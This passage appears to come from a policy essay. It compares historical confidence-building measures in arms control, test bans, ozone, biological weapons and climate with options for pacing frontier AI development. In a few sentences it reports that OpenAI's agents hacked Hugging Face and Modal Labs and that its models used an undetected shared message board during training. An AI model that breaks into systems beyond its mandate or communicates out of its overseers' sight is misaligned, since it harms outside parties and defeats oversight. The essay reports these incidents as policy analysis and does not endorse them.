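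The Stockholm agreement probably made inspections easier to accept the next time, but Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy was a cause of both agreements. Richter concludes that the early measures could develop only once relations had improved. Lundin, a Swedish diplomat who followed the talks, is more favorable to step-by-step measures in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019). Lundin recalls that Soviet leaders had to order their generals to accept inspections, and that Western commanders also disliked having observers around. But Lundin advises "extreme caution" about what caused the end of the Cold War, and notes that much of the disarmament that followed was unilateral.

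The 1990 treaty lasted about as long as the good relations that made it possible. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members froze their participation within hours, as the Associated Press's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws* (2023) reported.

### Twenty years of seismology before the test ban

Underground nuclear tests can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow after suspicious tremors. This is largely why the partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

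In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect nuclear tests together. Console's *The GSE Story* traces the idea to Swedish proposals that spring. The group had no treaty to support, and American, British and Soviet talks on a test ban ended without agreement in 1980, but the seismologists continued. They designed a network, ran international trials of it in 1984 and 1991, and began a full-scale trial in 1995. Members later credited the group's progress to its long mandate, its freedom to choose its own leaders, and the many scientific institutes that contributed staff and equipment.

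Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests started in 1994. The mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required diplomats to take the seismologists' work into account. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring to be the most developed of the four detection methods planned for the treaty, largely because of that work. The networks for the other three methods, which detect radioactive particles, sound waves in the sea and sound waves in the air, follow the same model.

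The technical work shortened the negotiations and gave the treaty a monitoring system people had already tried out. The motive for a ban came instead from the end of the Cold War and from a promise the nuclear powers made in 1995, when they wanted other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Its supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) calls this an unusual ending. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The CTBTO (2025), which runs the monitoring network, lists nine whose ratification is still needed: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

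The US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999 counts against the expectation that better verification will bring political agreement. The vote followed two decades of joint work on detecting violations, yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recalls that Republican senators opposed the treaty partly because they thought other countries could cheat undetected.

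The monitoring network operates anyway, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. That restraint may not last. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), although the United States had not done so by September 2026.

### The ozone layer

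The ozone agreements are the best example of a modest treaty that quickly led to a strict one. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* begins with an international plan for research and monitoring in 1977. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a treaty and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* explains that countries could not agree on controls and that many doubted the science or the available technology.

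The delegates in Vienna also agreed to keep negotiating about CFCs and, if possible, to hold a conference in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

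The Vienna Convention helped governments agree quickly by giving them a place to negotiate, a date already set for talks and a shared body of research. Its legal force can't explain the speed, because it didn't take effect until 1988, a year after they had agreed on the limits. Circumstances that no convention could have created also helped. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible.

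De Burca (2013) treats the Montreal Protocol as a case of "experimentalist governance", in which members agree on broad goals, monitor one another and keep revising the rules. This suits problems whose causes are very uncertain, because members don't have to get the limits right the first time. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, describes such a convention as an empty shell that later protocols fill. Diplomats later copied the approach for climate change and biodiversity, where adding the protocols has been much harder.

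### Biological weapons

The ban on biological weapons came before the modest measures meant to make it credible. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring such weapons (United Nations, 2025). It included no way to check compliance. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

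Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) never sent any confidence-building returns. Fewer than 100 did so each year until 2023, when 106 sent them, and the number rose to 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events (2025). That is roughly 60% of the members, almost four decades after the exchange began. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, adds that nobody can be confident the returns are complete or accurate, that few people analyse them, and that many are not public. The Soviet Union sent returns in the late 1980s while it was running an enormous secret weapons programme.

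From 1995, negotiators tried to add real checks by drafting a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. That autumn they proposed milder steps, including national laws against biological weapons and a code of conduct for scientists.

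The United States objected to the inspections themselves, so the information exchange was not to blame for this failure. But the exchange hadn't helped either, because it had given governments no practice at inspecting a laboratory without learning its secrets, which was the problem the protocol had to solve.

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the convention, possibly with legally binding measures. CBW Events reports that members held no substantive discussions at the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024. In December 2025, the group still had only a draft of its final report (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

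### "No regrets" in climate policy

The first Bush administration used the phrase "no regrets" for climate measures, such as saving energy, that would be worth taking even if global warming turned out to be harmless. Secretary of State James Baker presented the idea to an international meeting in January 1989. Defenders of the policy argued that the science was uncertain, that binding cuts might be very expensive, and that sensible steps taken for other reasons would reduce emissions in the meantime. In 1991, the administration calculated that its measures would keep total American greenhouse emissions in 2000 no higher than in 1987.

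Critics replied that much of this reduction came from phasing out CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol already required, and that carbon dioxide emissions would keep rising. The European Community had decided in 1990 to stabilize its carbon dioxide emissions at that year's level by 2000, and wanted a treaty that bound others to do the same. American negotiators insisted on removing binding targets from the 1992 climate convention. Carlo Ripa di Meana, the Community's environment commissioner, boycotted the Rio summit.

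The policy also failed by its own standard. In 1991, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the country could cut or offset its emissions by 10–40% at low cost or a net saving. Emissions instead rose by roughly 14% between 1990 and 2000, so calling measures "no regrets" evidently wasn't enough to get them widely adopted.

It is harder to say whether Bush's policy delayed binding limits. It gave opponents of a target a respectable alternative to propose. But Bill Clinton, who became president in 1993 and wanted to go further, failed to get a broad energy tax through Congress that year. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Opposition that strong would probably have stopped a binding limit whatever Bush had called his policy.

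### Whether a mild measure lowers support for a strict one

Experiments can test part of the critics' argument, though they can't show what would have happened in the 1990s without the "no regrets" policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019. They explain in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they began the work after the economist Richard Thaler pointed out how little evidence there was that mild policies displace stronger ones.

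Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. Others could also choose a "green nudge", which would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. These participants could adopt both policies. In some later versions, participants decided on one policy before they heard about the other.

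| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green nudge, costs stressed | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge, about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge decided before the tax | 409 | 61% | 43% |
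| Same, with policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Two of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but the climate experiments together show a clear, modest effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The pensions result helps to explain it, because only a nudge aimed at the same problem as the tax lowered support for the tax. If people just disliked adopting two policies at once, any nudge should have done so. Deciding on the tax first also didn't make people less keen on the nudge.

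The graduates, whose expertise evidently didn't protect them, are the most relevant group for diplomacy because 54% of the full sample of 641 had held jobs involving public policy.

The last experiment tested two remedies on 757 people. Support for the tax was 70% when they considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% if they first read that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73% if they read that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. The researchers conclude that people had false hope of a painless solution because of the nudge, and that a sentence or two of honest information could remove that hope.

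In these experiments, individuals made hypothetical choices about domestic policy within minutes. Governments negotiate with rivals for years and may know that an easy measure is insufficient. The experiments show a tendency toward substitution, but they can't show how large it would be in a treaty negotiation.

### How early policies build support for stricter ones

*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, by contrast, argues that few international regimes appear fully formed. They usually become broader and deeper as members gain confidence in one another and in the regime. The paper applies this argument to climate change but says it isn't clear which steps should come first.

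Research on domestic climate policy is more specific about how early measures can lead to stricter ones. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that support for renewable energy creates companies and workers who profit from it and later lobby for a price on carbon. Many of the places that now price carbon had subsidised or required renewable energy first. In a 2018 study of Germany and California, Michael Pahle and colleagues described four obstacles that early policies can reduce: high costs, powerful opponents, weak institutions and the fear that other countries will free-ride. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power, for example, helped make panels cheap worldwide, which lowered the cost of strict climate policy even for countries that had paid nothing.

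This evidence has weaknesses too. A country that subsidises solar power may do so because its voters already care about the climate, in which case they would have supported a carbon price anyway.

The two bodies of research are compatible because they are about different kinds of early measure. A green nudge doesn't lower the cost of the carbon tax and gives hardly anyone a reason to lobby for it, whereas subsidies that build an industry lower that cost and give more people a reason to lobby for the tax. The experiments also ended before any early policy could have had such effects.

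### What separates progress from stalling

| Case | Main obstacle to the larger agreement | Whether the modest measure reduced it | Whether the main holdout came round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies in Europe | Soviet resistance to openness and inspections | Yes, but only after 1986 | Yes, under Gorbachev |
| Nuclear tests | Doubts about detection, and the wish to keep testing | The doubts, mostly | In part: the US signed but did not ratify |
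| Ozone layer | Uncertain science and reluctant industry | The science | Yes: the European Community accepted controls in 1987 |
| Biological weapons | Fear that inspections would miss cheats and expose secrets | No | No |
| Climate | The cost of using less fossil fuel | Hardly | No |

The last column fits the outcomes best, but this is almost true by definition, because a treaty needs the consent of those who had refused it. None of the modest measures seems to have changed a holdout's mind by itself. Gorbachev also wanted to end the Soviet Union's isolation, and DuPont also expected to have substitutes for CFCs.

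The third column is more useful to anyone designing a measure. The Stockholm agreement gave armies practice with inspectors, and the seismologists built the network that a test ban would need. When politics changed, negotiators could use both almost immediately. The biological returns and the "no regrets" measures did not address the hard part of the next agreement, so they would have helped little even if the US government had been willing.

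Most of the successful agreements also let countries check what others reported. Under the Stockholm rules, a false statement about an exercise could bring inspectors within 36 hours. Countries could also compare one another's seismic data. Nobody had a comparable way to check a biological declaration. The early Helsinki notices were nearly as weak, but they eventually led to larger agreements, so a poor first version can still succeed if its members keep meeting to improve it.

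A scheduled next step seems helpful, but not enough, for turning a small agreement into a larger one. The Helsinki Final Act had follow-up conferences, and the Vienna Convention on ozone had a target date for a protocol. But the Biological Weapons Convention has also had regular review conferences since 1980, and the parties to the UN climate convention have met almost every year since 1995.

### How much five cases can show

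Three of the five modest measures preceded a larger treaty. Even a random sample with that result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the success rate, and these five aren't a random sample. Historians remember the Helsinki notices because a treaty followed, while an exchange of military data that led nowhere is unlikely to appear on anyone's list. Several of the accounts also come from participants, who have some reason to think their work was important.

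The count also depends on the definition of success. If success means a treaty that is in force and still has its main members, only the Montreal Protocol qualifies. A broader definition could include the test ban network, which has monitored the world for decades without a treaty in force.

Governments have also agreed to some limits without much preparation. In 1921–22, the leading naval powers negotiated a cap on battleships in under three months, with no earlier system of inspections or data exchange. They had less need for such a system because they could count one another's battleships fairly easily. This suggests that preparation is most valuable where compliance is hard to verify, as it was with underground nuclear tests and is with AI training.

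Some successes also took much longer than others. The treaty on European armies came 15 years after Helsinki, and the test ban came 20 years after the seismologists began work. Montreal came only two and a half years after Vienna, but ten years after the first research plan.

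## Ordering the steps so that the hard decisions are not put off

A government that wants all five measures still has to decide when to take up binding limits. It could build the foundations first and return to limits later, or press for a halt immediately. It could also assume that no serious agreement will come before a disaster, and prepare now for the negotiations that would follow one. Each plan has capable defenders, and the plans' first steps overlap more than one might expect.

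### Preparing to slow down without deciding to

OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets developed, in one country or worldwide. The signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow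 down yet.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures on the letter, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories want very different futures. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who writes as viemccoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but considered it negligent to have no plan for one.

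This is better evidence that people with opposed forecasts will support international preparations than the joint essay in Asterisk is. But the signatories mostly work for American companies, and none of them had to consider what a chip count would reveal about China.

Supporters of foundations-first also argue that building verification tools first could make a treaty more likely as well as more workable. Governments are reluctant to accept a limit they can't check, and Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could catalyze agreements.

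Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found the letter too soft. Soares argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large, and that the engineers would look bad if they opened their statement by praising the better commutes the bridge might bring. Soares wanted the signatories to write that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many people would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

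Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures, but the soft wording has a drawback. The signatories named no date or event at which preparation should turn into a decision, so a government could fund a few research projects and claim it had done what they asked.

### Halting while a halt is still enforceable

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers, sets out a detailed plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, but people could keep using existing models. The limit on training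 is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations by early 2025.

The researchers argue that governments shouldn't wait for proof of danger, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, and the proof may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build large secret data centres, which the researchers think probably don't exist yet.

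These arguments all imply that a late limit will be worth little, but they don't count against hotlines or chip registers, which the researchers don't oppose. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, so they propose reaching it in stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency. Aaron Scher co-wrote both this plan and the verification report with Thiergart. Supporters of a halt would therefore begin much as the letter's signatories would, but they would announce the intended goal from the start.

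The researchers admit that a halt would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, expose some secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Winter and Bullock made the same objection, which applies mainly to a halt that does not include China.

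Amodei nevertheless gives one of the better arguments for slowing down soon. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have wasted the time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are far more informative, he argued, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The MIRI researchers guessed in 2025 that an American pause would give about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without global enforcement would give a couple of years. So even an agreement that the MIRI researchers consider inadequate might provide the time Amodei wants.

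### Preparing for the negotiations after a shock

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful agreements are nearly impossible before powerful AI arrives. The United States can get most of what it wants on AI through its own laws, so it has little reason to make concessions for a treaty. Other governments don't yet see how much is at stake. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, India and the European Union hardly fought over their places, which Leicht takes as evidence that their diplomats weren't paying attention.

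Long negotiations make this worse, because a government that starts negotiating about deepfakes may be worried about jobs or weapons by the time the text is ready. Ministers then take over from technical staff, and they don't trust deals that other people made for other reasons. Leicht says the EU's AI Act almost failed this way after AI became a mainstream political issue.

Leicht would therefore focus on reacting well to events. After a pathogen attack, or once an arms race becomes too expensive, leaders' interests may suddenly and briefly align. Experts should prepare by explaining AI to possible mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar, and by writing narrow proposals that leaders can adopt separately in a crisis meeting. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of what angry leaders can do in such meetings when they sideline experts.

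Events in September 2026 fit this account fairly well. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Donald Trump used the meeting to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Three days later, the White House announced the incident channel with China, a narrow deal between two governments that followed an accident. But the accident did little damage, so leaders can evidently agree on something before a catastrophe.

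Leicht's plan has two weaknesses. Diplomats can set aside a draft treaty until they need it, but they can't set aside a register of chips or trained inspectors. The plan also assumes governments will survive the shock with enough control to negotiate. That is likely after a cyberattack by criminals, but if alignment is hard, the event that finally persuades leaders might be one they can't reverse.

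### Which beliefs decide between the plans

Extending the invented payoff table shows where the disagreement lies. Under hard alignment, foundations alone scored 10 and an immediate limit scored 40. Suppose foundations lead, with probability p, to a later limit that scores 35, which governments impose only if alignment turns out to be hard. Foundations-first then has an expected score of 10 + 25p and a regret of 30 − 25p under hard alignment.

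| Option | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations first, p = 0 | 92 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Foundations first, p = 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 18 | 22 |
| Foundations first, p = 0.6 | 92 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Foundations first, p = 1 | 92 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Binding limit now | 70 | 65 | 40 | 22 |

If p is above 0.32, foundations-first has a lower maximum regret than an immediate limit. There are too few historical cases to show whether p is that high.

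The table also overstates the case for an immediate limit, because governments can't simply choose to have one. Suppose pressing for it succeeds with probability r and otherwise leaves no cooperation. Under hard alignment, pressing has an expected score of 5 + 35r, and foundations-first does better if p exceeds 1.4r − 0.2. The last column repeats the calculation for a late limit that scores only 20.

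| Chance that pressing now succeeds (r) | Expected score of pressing now | p that foundations-first must exceed, late limit worth 35 | Same, late limit worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 22.5 | 50% | No p is high enough |

If pressing has a one-in-five chance of leading to a limit, foundations-first needs only a slim chance of leading to one to do as well. If pressing has an even chance, foundations-first needs an even chance too. When r is below about 14%, foundations-first does better even if it never leads to a limit. At both values of r in the table, foundations-first also does better if alignment is easy or moderately hard, so the argument for pressing now depends entirely on the possibility that alignment is hard.

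Leicht's argument implies that r is close to zero. The MIRI researchers would accept that r is low today, but they think campaigning could raise it, because leaders who understood the danger would act. Their arguments about secret data centres and dangerous models also support the last column, in which waiting ruins much of a limit's value. The case for foundations-first depends on p being reasonably high and on the late limit arriving while it can still do some good.

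These probabilities are not independent, because a president who took the danger seriously would raise both p and r. Governments also have some control over p, since they can design the foundations to lead to further steps.

### Deadlines, and the red lines due in 2026

The simplest way to keep preparation from continuing indefinitely is to set a deadline. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviors and uses to prohibit, and to be ready to enforce the agreement.

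With 26 days left, governments have not agreed on such a list. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

Campaigners set this deadline, so no government broke a promise by missing it. The ministers who promised common risk thresholds at Seoul did break a promise, but they faced no consequences either. A useful deadline needs a consequence for missing it. Two governments could agree that if their officials haven't settled on a threshold by June, the leaders will take over the talks and both sides will publish their last offers. Embarrassment is a mild penalty, but governments might accept it in advance.

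Even a strict deadline can produce an agreement with little substance, because negotiators who are short of time will sign whatever they already agree on. The promise therefore has to specify what negotiators must deliver. For example, "a list of five abilities that require a halt, with a test for each" is much harder to fake than "progress on red lines".

### Triggers and conditional treaties

Governments that can't agree to a limit today might agree on what would justify one, as Martin and colleagues suggested. *Coordinated Pausing* is an early proposal of this kind for AI companies, in which developers pause together when an evaluation gives dangerous results. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is in deciding how much danger is sufficient, which Seoul's ministers never agreed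 on.

Separate triggers for talks and for limits would help. Talks are a small burden, so their trigger can be sensitive. For example, ministers might have to meet within three days if a developer can't confirm that it has stopped one of its agents. Either government should be able to call the meeting without the other's consent, or the two will argue about whether the trigger applies. A limit is a far greater burden, so its trigger has to be harder to meet, and both sides have to be able to measure it.

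Any trigger fails if nobody notices the event. OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Altman said the attack forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios. The attack was a trigger of sorts, but the pause came after the damage, and no rival had to pause. Developers could also stop just short of a measured threshold, and governments could move the threshold when a valuable model approached it. Regular exercises with made-up cases would at least show whether officials agree about which events count as triggers.

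A conditional treaty deals with a different fear, that whoever slows down first will lose. Each government ratifies a limit that takes effect only when the others have ratified it too, so no government has to slow down first. Companies could make a similar bargain. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. But Amodei has pointed out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

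The conditions for taking effect can ruin such a treaty. If many named countries must first ratify it, each of them has a veto, which is why the nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after 30 years. A treaty that requires only the United States and China could start sooner, but MIRI estimates it would hold off the danger for just a couple of years unless others joined. Starting with two countries still seems better, provided they use those years to recruit the rest.

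A government might also ratify because it expects the condition never to be met, so it can look responsible without giving anything up. The best safeguard is to have some duties start immediately, such as admitting inspectors to a few sites, even though the limit applies only once the condition is met.

### Reviews and parallel talks

A review clause requires members to reconsider an agreement after a set time. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is reviewed every five years, which would be much too slow for AI. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer under a cap of 10²⁴ operations could after five years match what originally took about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The MIRI researchers want to restrict research partly for this reason. They also cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations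 needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years' progress. A jump like that could happen even between yearly reviews, so any member should be able to call a review early.

Reviews can also weaken an agreement, because they give members who dislike a limit a regular chance to loosen it. One answer is to let technical staff tighten a threshold quickly but require every member's consent to relax it. Neither the United States nor China would like giving staff that power, so both would probably insist on being able to overrule the staff's decisions.

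Governments could avoid choosing a sequence by negotiating limits while they build the foundations. If r is 20% and p is 30%, foundations-first has an expected score of 17.5 under hard alignment. Doing both raises the expected score to 22, provided a failed attempt at a limit doesn't harm the foundations or the chances of a later limit. Doing both still scores slightly higher than foundations-first if a failed attempt cuts the chance of a later limit from 30% to 8%.

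The advantage disappears if a failed attempt would also make the foundations fail, because the expected score is then 12, the same as for pressing alone. The foundations could easily fail this way if one government refused to open the hotline until the other accepted a cap. The two sets of talks therefore need separate teams and a rule that neither has to wait for the other. Small foreign ministries may not have enough AI experts for two teams, but the United States and China do.

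Mowshowitz, who before the Hugging Face attack did not favour slowing all the companies down, likewise warned against building only monitoring and export controls, because diplomacy takes time.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay suggests another way out of the choice, which is to begin with a very small limit. It proposes American legislation built on five principles:

- Companies would have to assess risks.
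- They would have to test and audit their models.
- Evaluators would work inside them with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Rules would pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

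The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a company produces a frontier model every 120 days and the wait adds its full length to that cycle, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using older models during the wait.

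The difference between 14 days and 60 shows how much competition weakens a voluntary limit, even at a company whose chief executive argues for a longer one. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

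Critics doubt that Anthropic should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered the September essay by pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to regulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and company liability but considers Anthropic's own standards "still woefully inadequate". Legislation would answer part of Karpf's objection, but it has largely stalled in Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although the White House may resist.

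A waiting period suits governments that disagree about alignment because a 14-day wait does little harm if alignment is easy, and they can lengthen it without negotiating a new kind of rule. If the United States and China both adopted one, they would also have to work out how to check which model did which research, which would give them practice at the hard part of a larger limit. The most obvious way the measure could fail is if governments never extend the wait beyond 14 days.

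Amodei also applauded the new US-China channel, but would keep the export controls that Beijing wants relaxed.

### Signs that a foundation has become a substitute

Governments rarely announce that they have given up on a harder agreement. Outsiders can look for the following signs instead.

| What to watch | The measure is a foundation | The measure is a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dates | Governments set a new date and explain the delay | The date passes without comment |
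| Work on limits | Named officials are writing a draft | Nobody has the job |
| Triggers | Officials rehearse them with made-up cases | Officials raise them as models come close |
| Bad test results | Some releases slip | Every model comes out on schedule |
| Difficult incidents | Both governments report their own failures | Each learns of the other's failures from the press |
| Public statements | Ministers say what the measure can't do | Ministers cite it as a reason not to discuss limits |

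One such sign on its own may have an innocent explanation. A date can slip because of an election, and an unbroken run of releases may mean that the models were safe. Several signs together would be hard to explain in these ways, especially if they lasted for a year.

The US-China channel already shows some signs of delay. It has no public opening date, and neither government has announced that anyone is working on a limit. After ten weeks it is too soon to conclude much from this, but it would look worse if both were still true in September 2027, a year after the announcement.

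Ministers' public statements may be the easiest way to tell whether a mild measure is replacing harder ones. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when people read how little the mild policy would achieve. If the two governments open their channel and tell the public that AI is now under control, they are using the channel as a substitute for the hard decisions.
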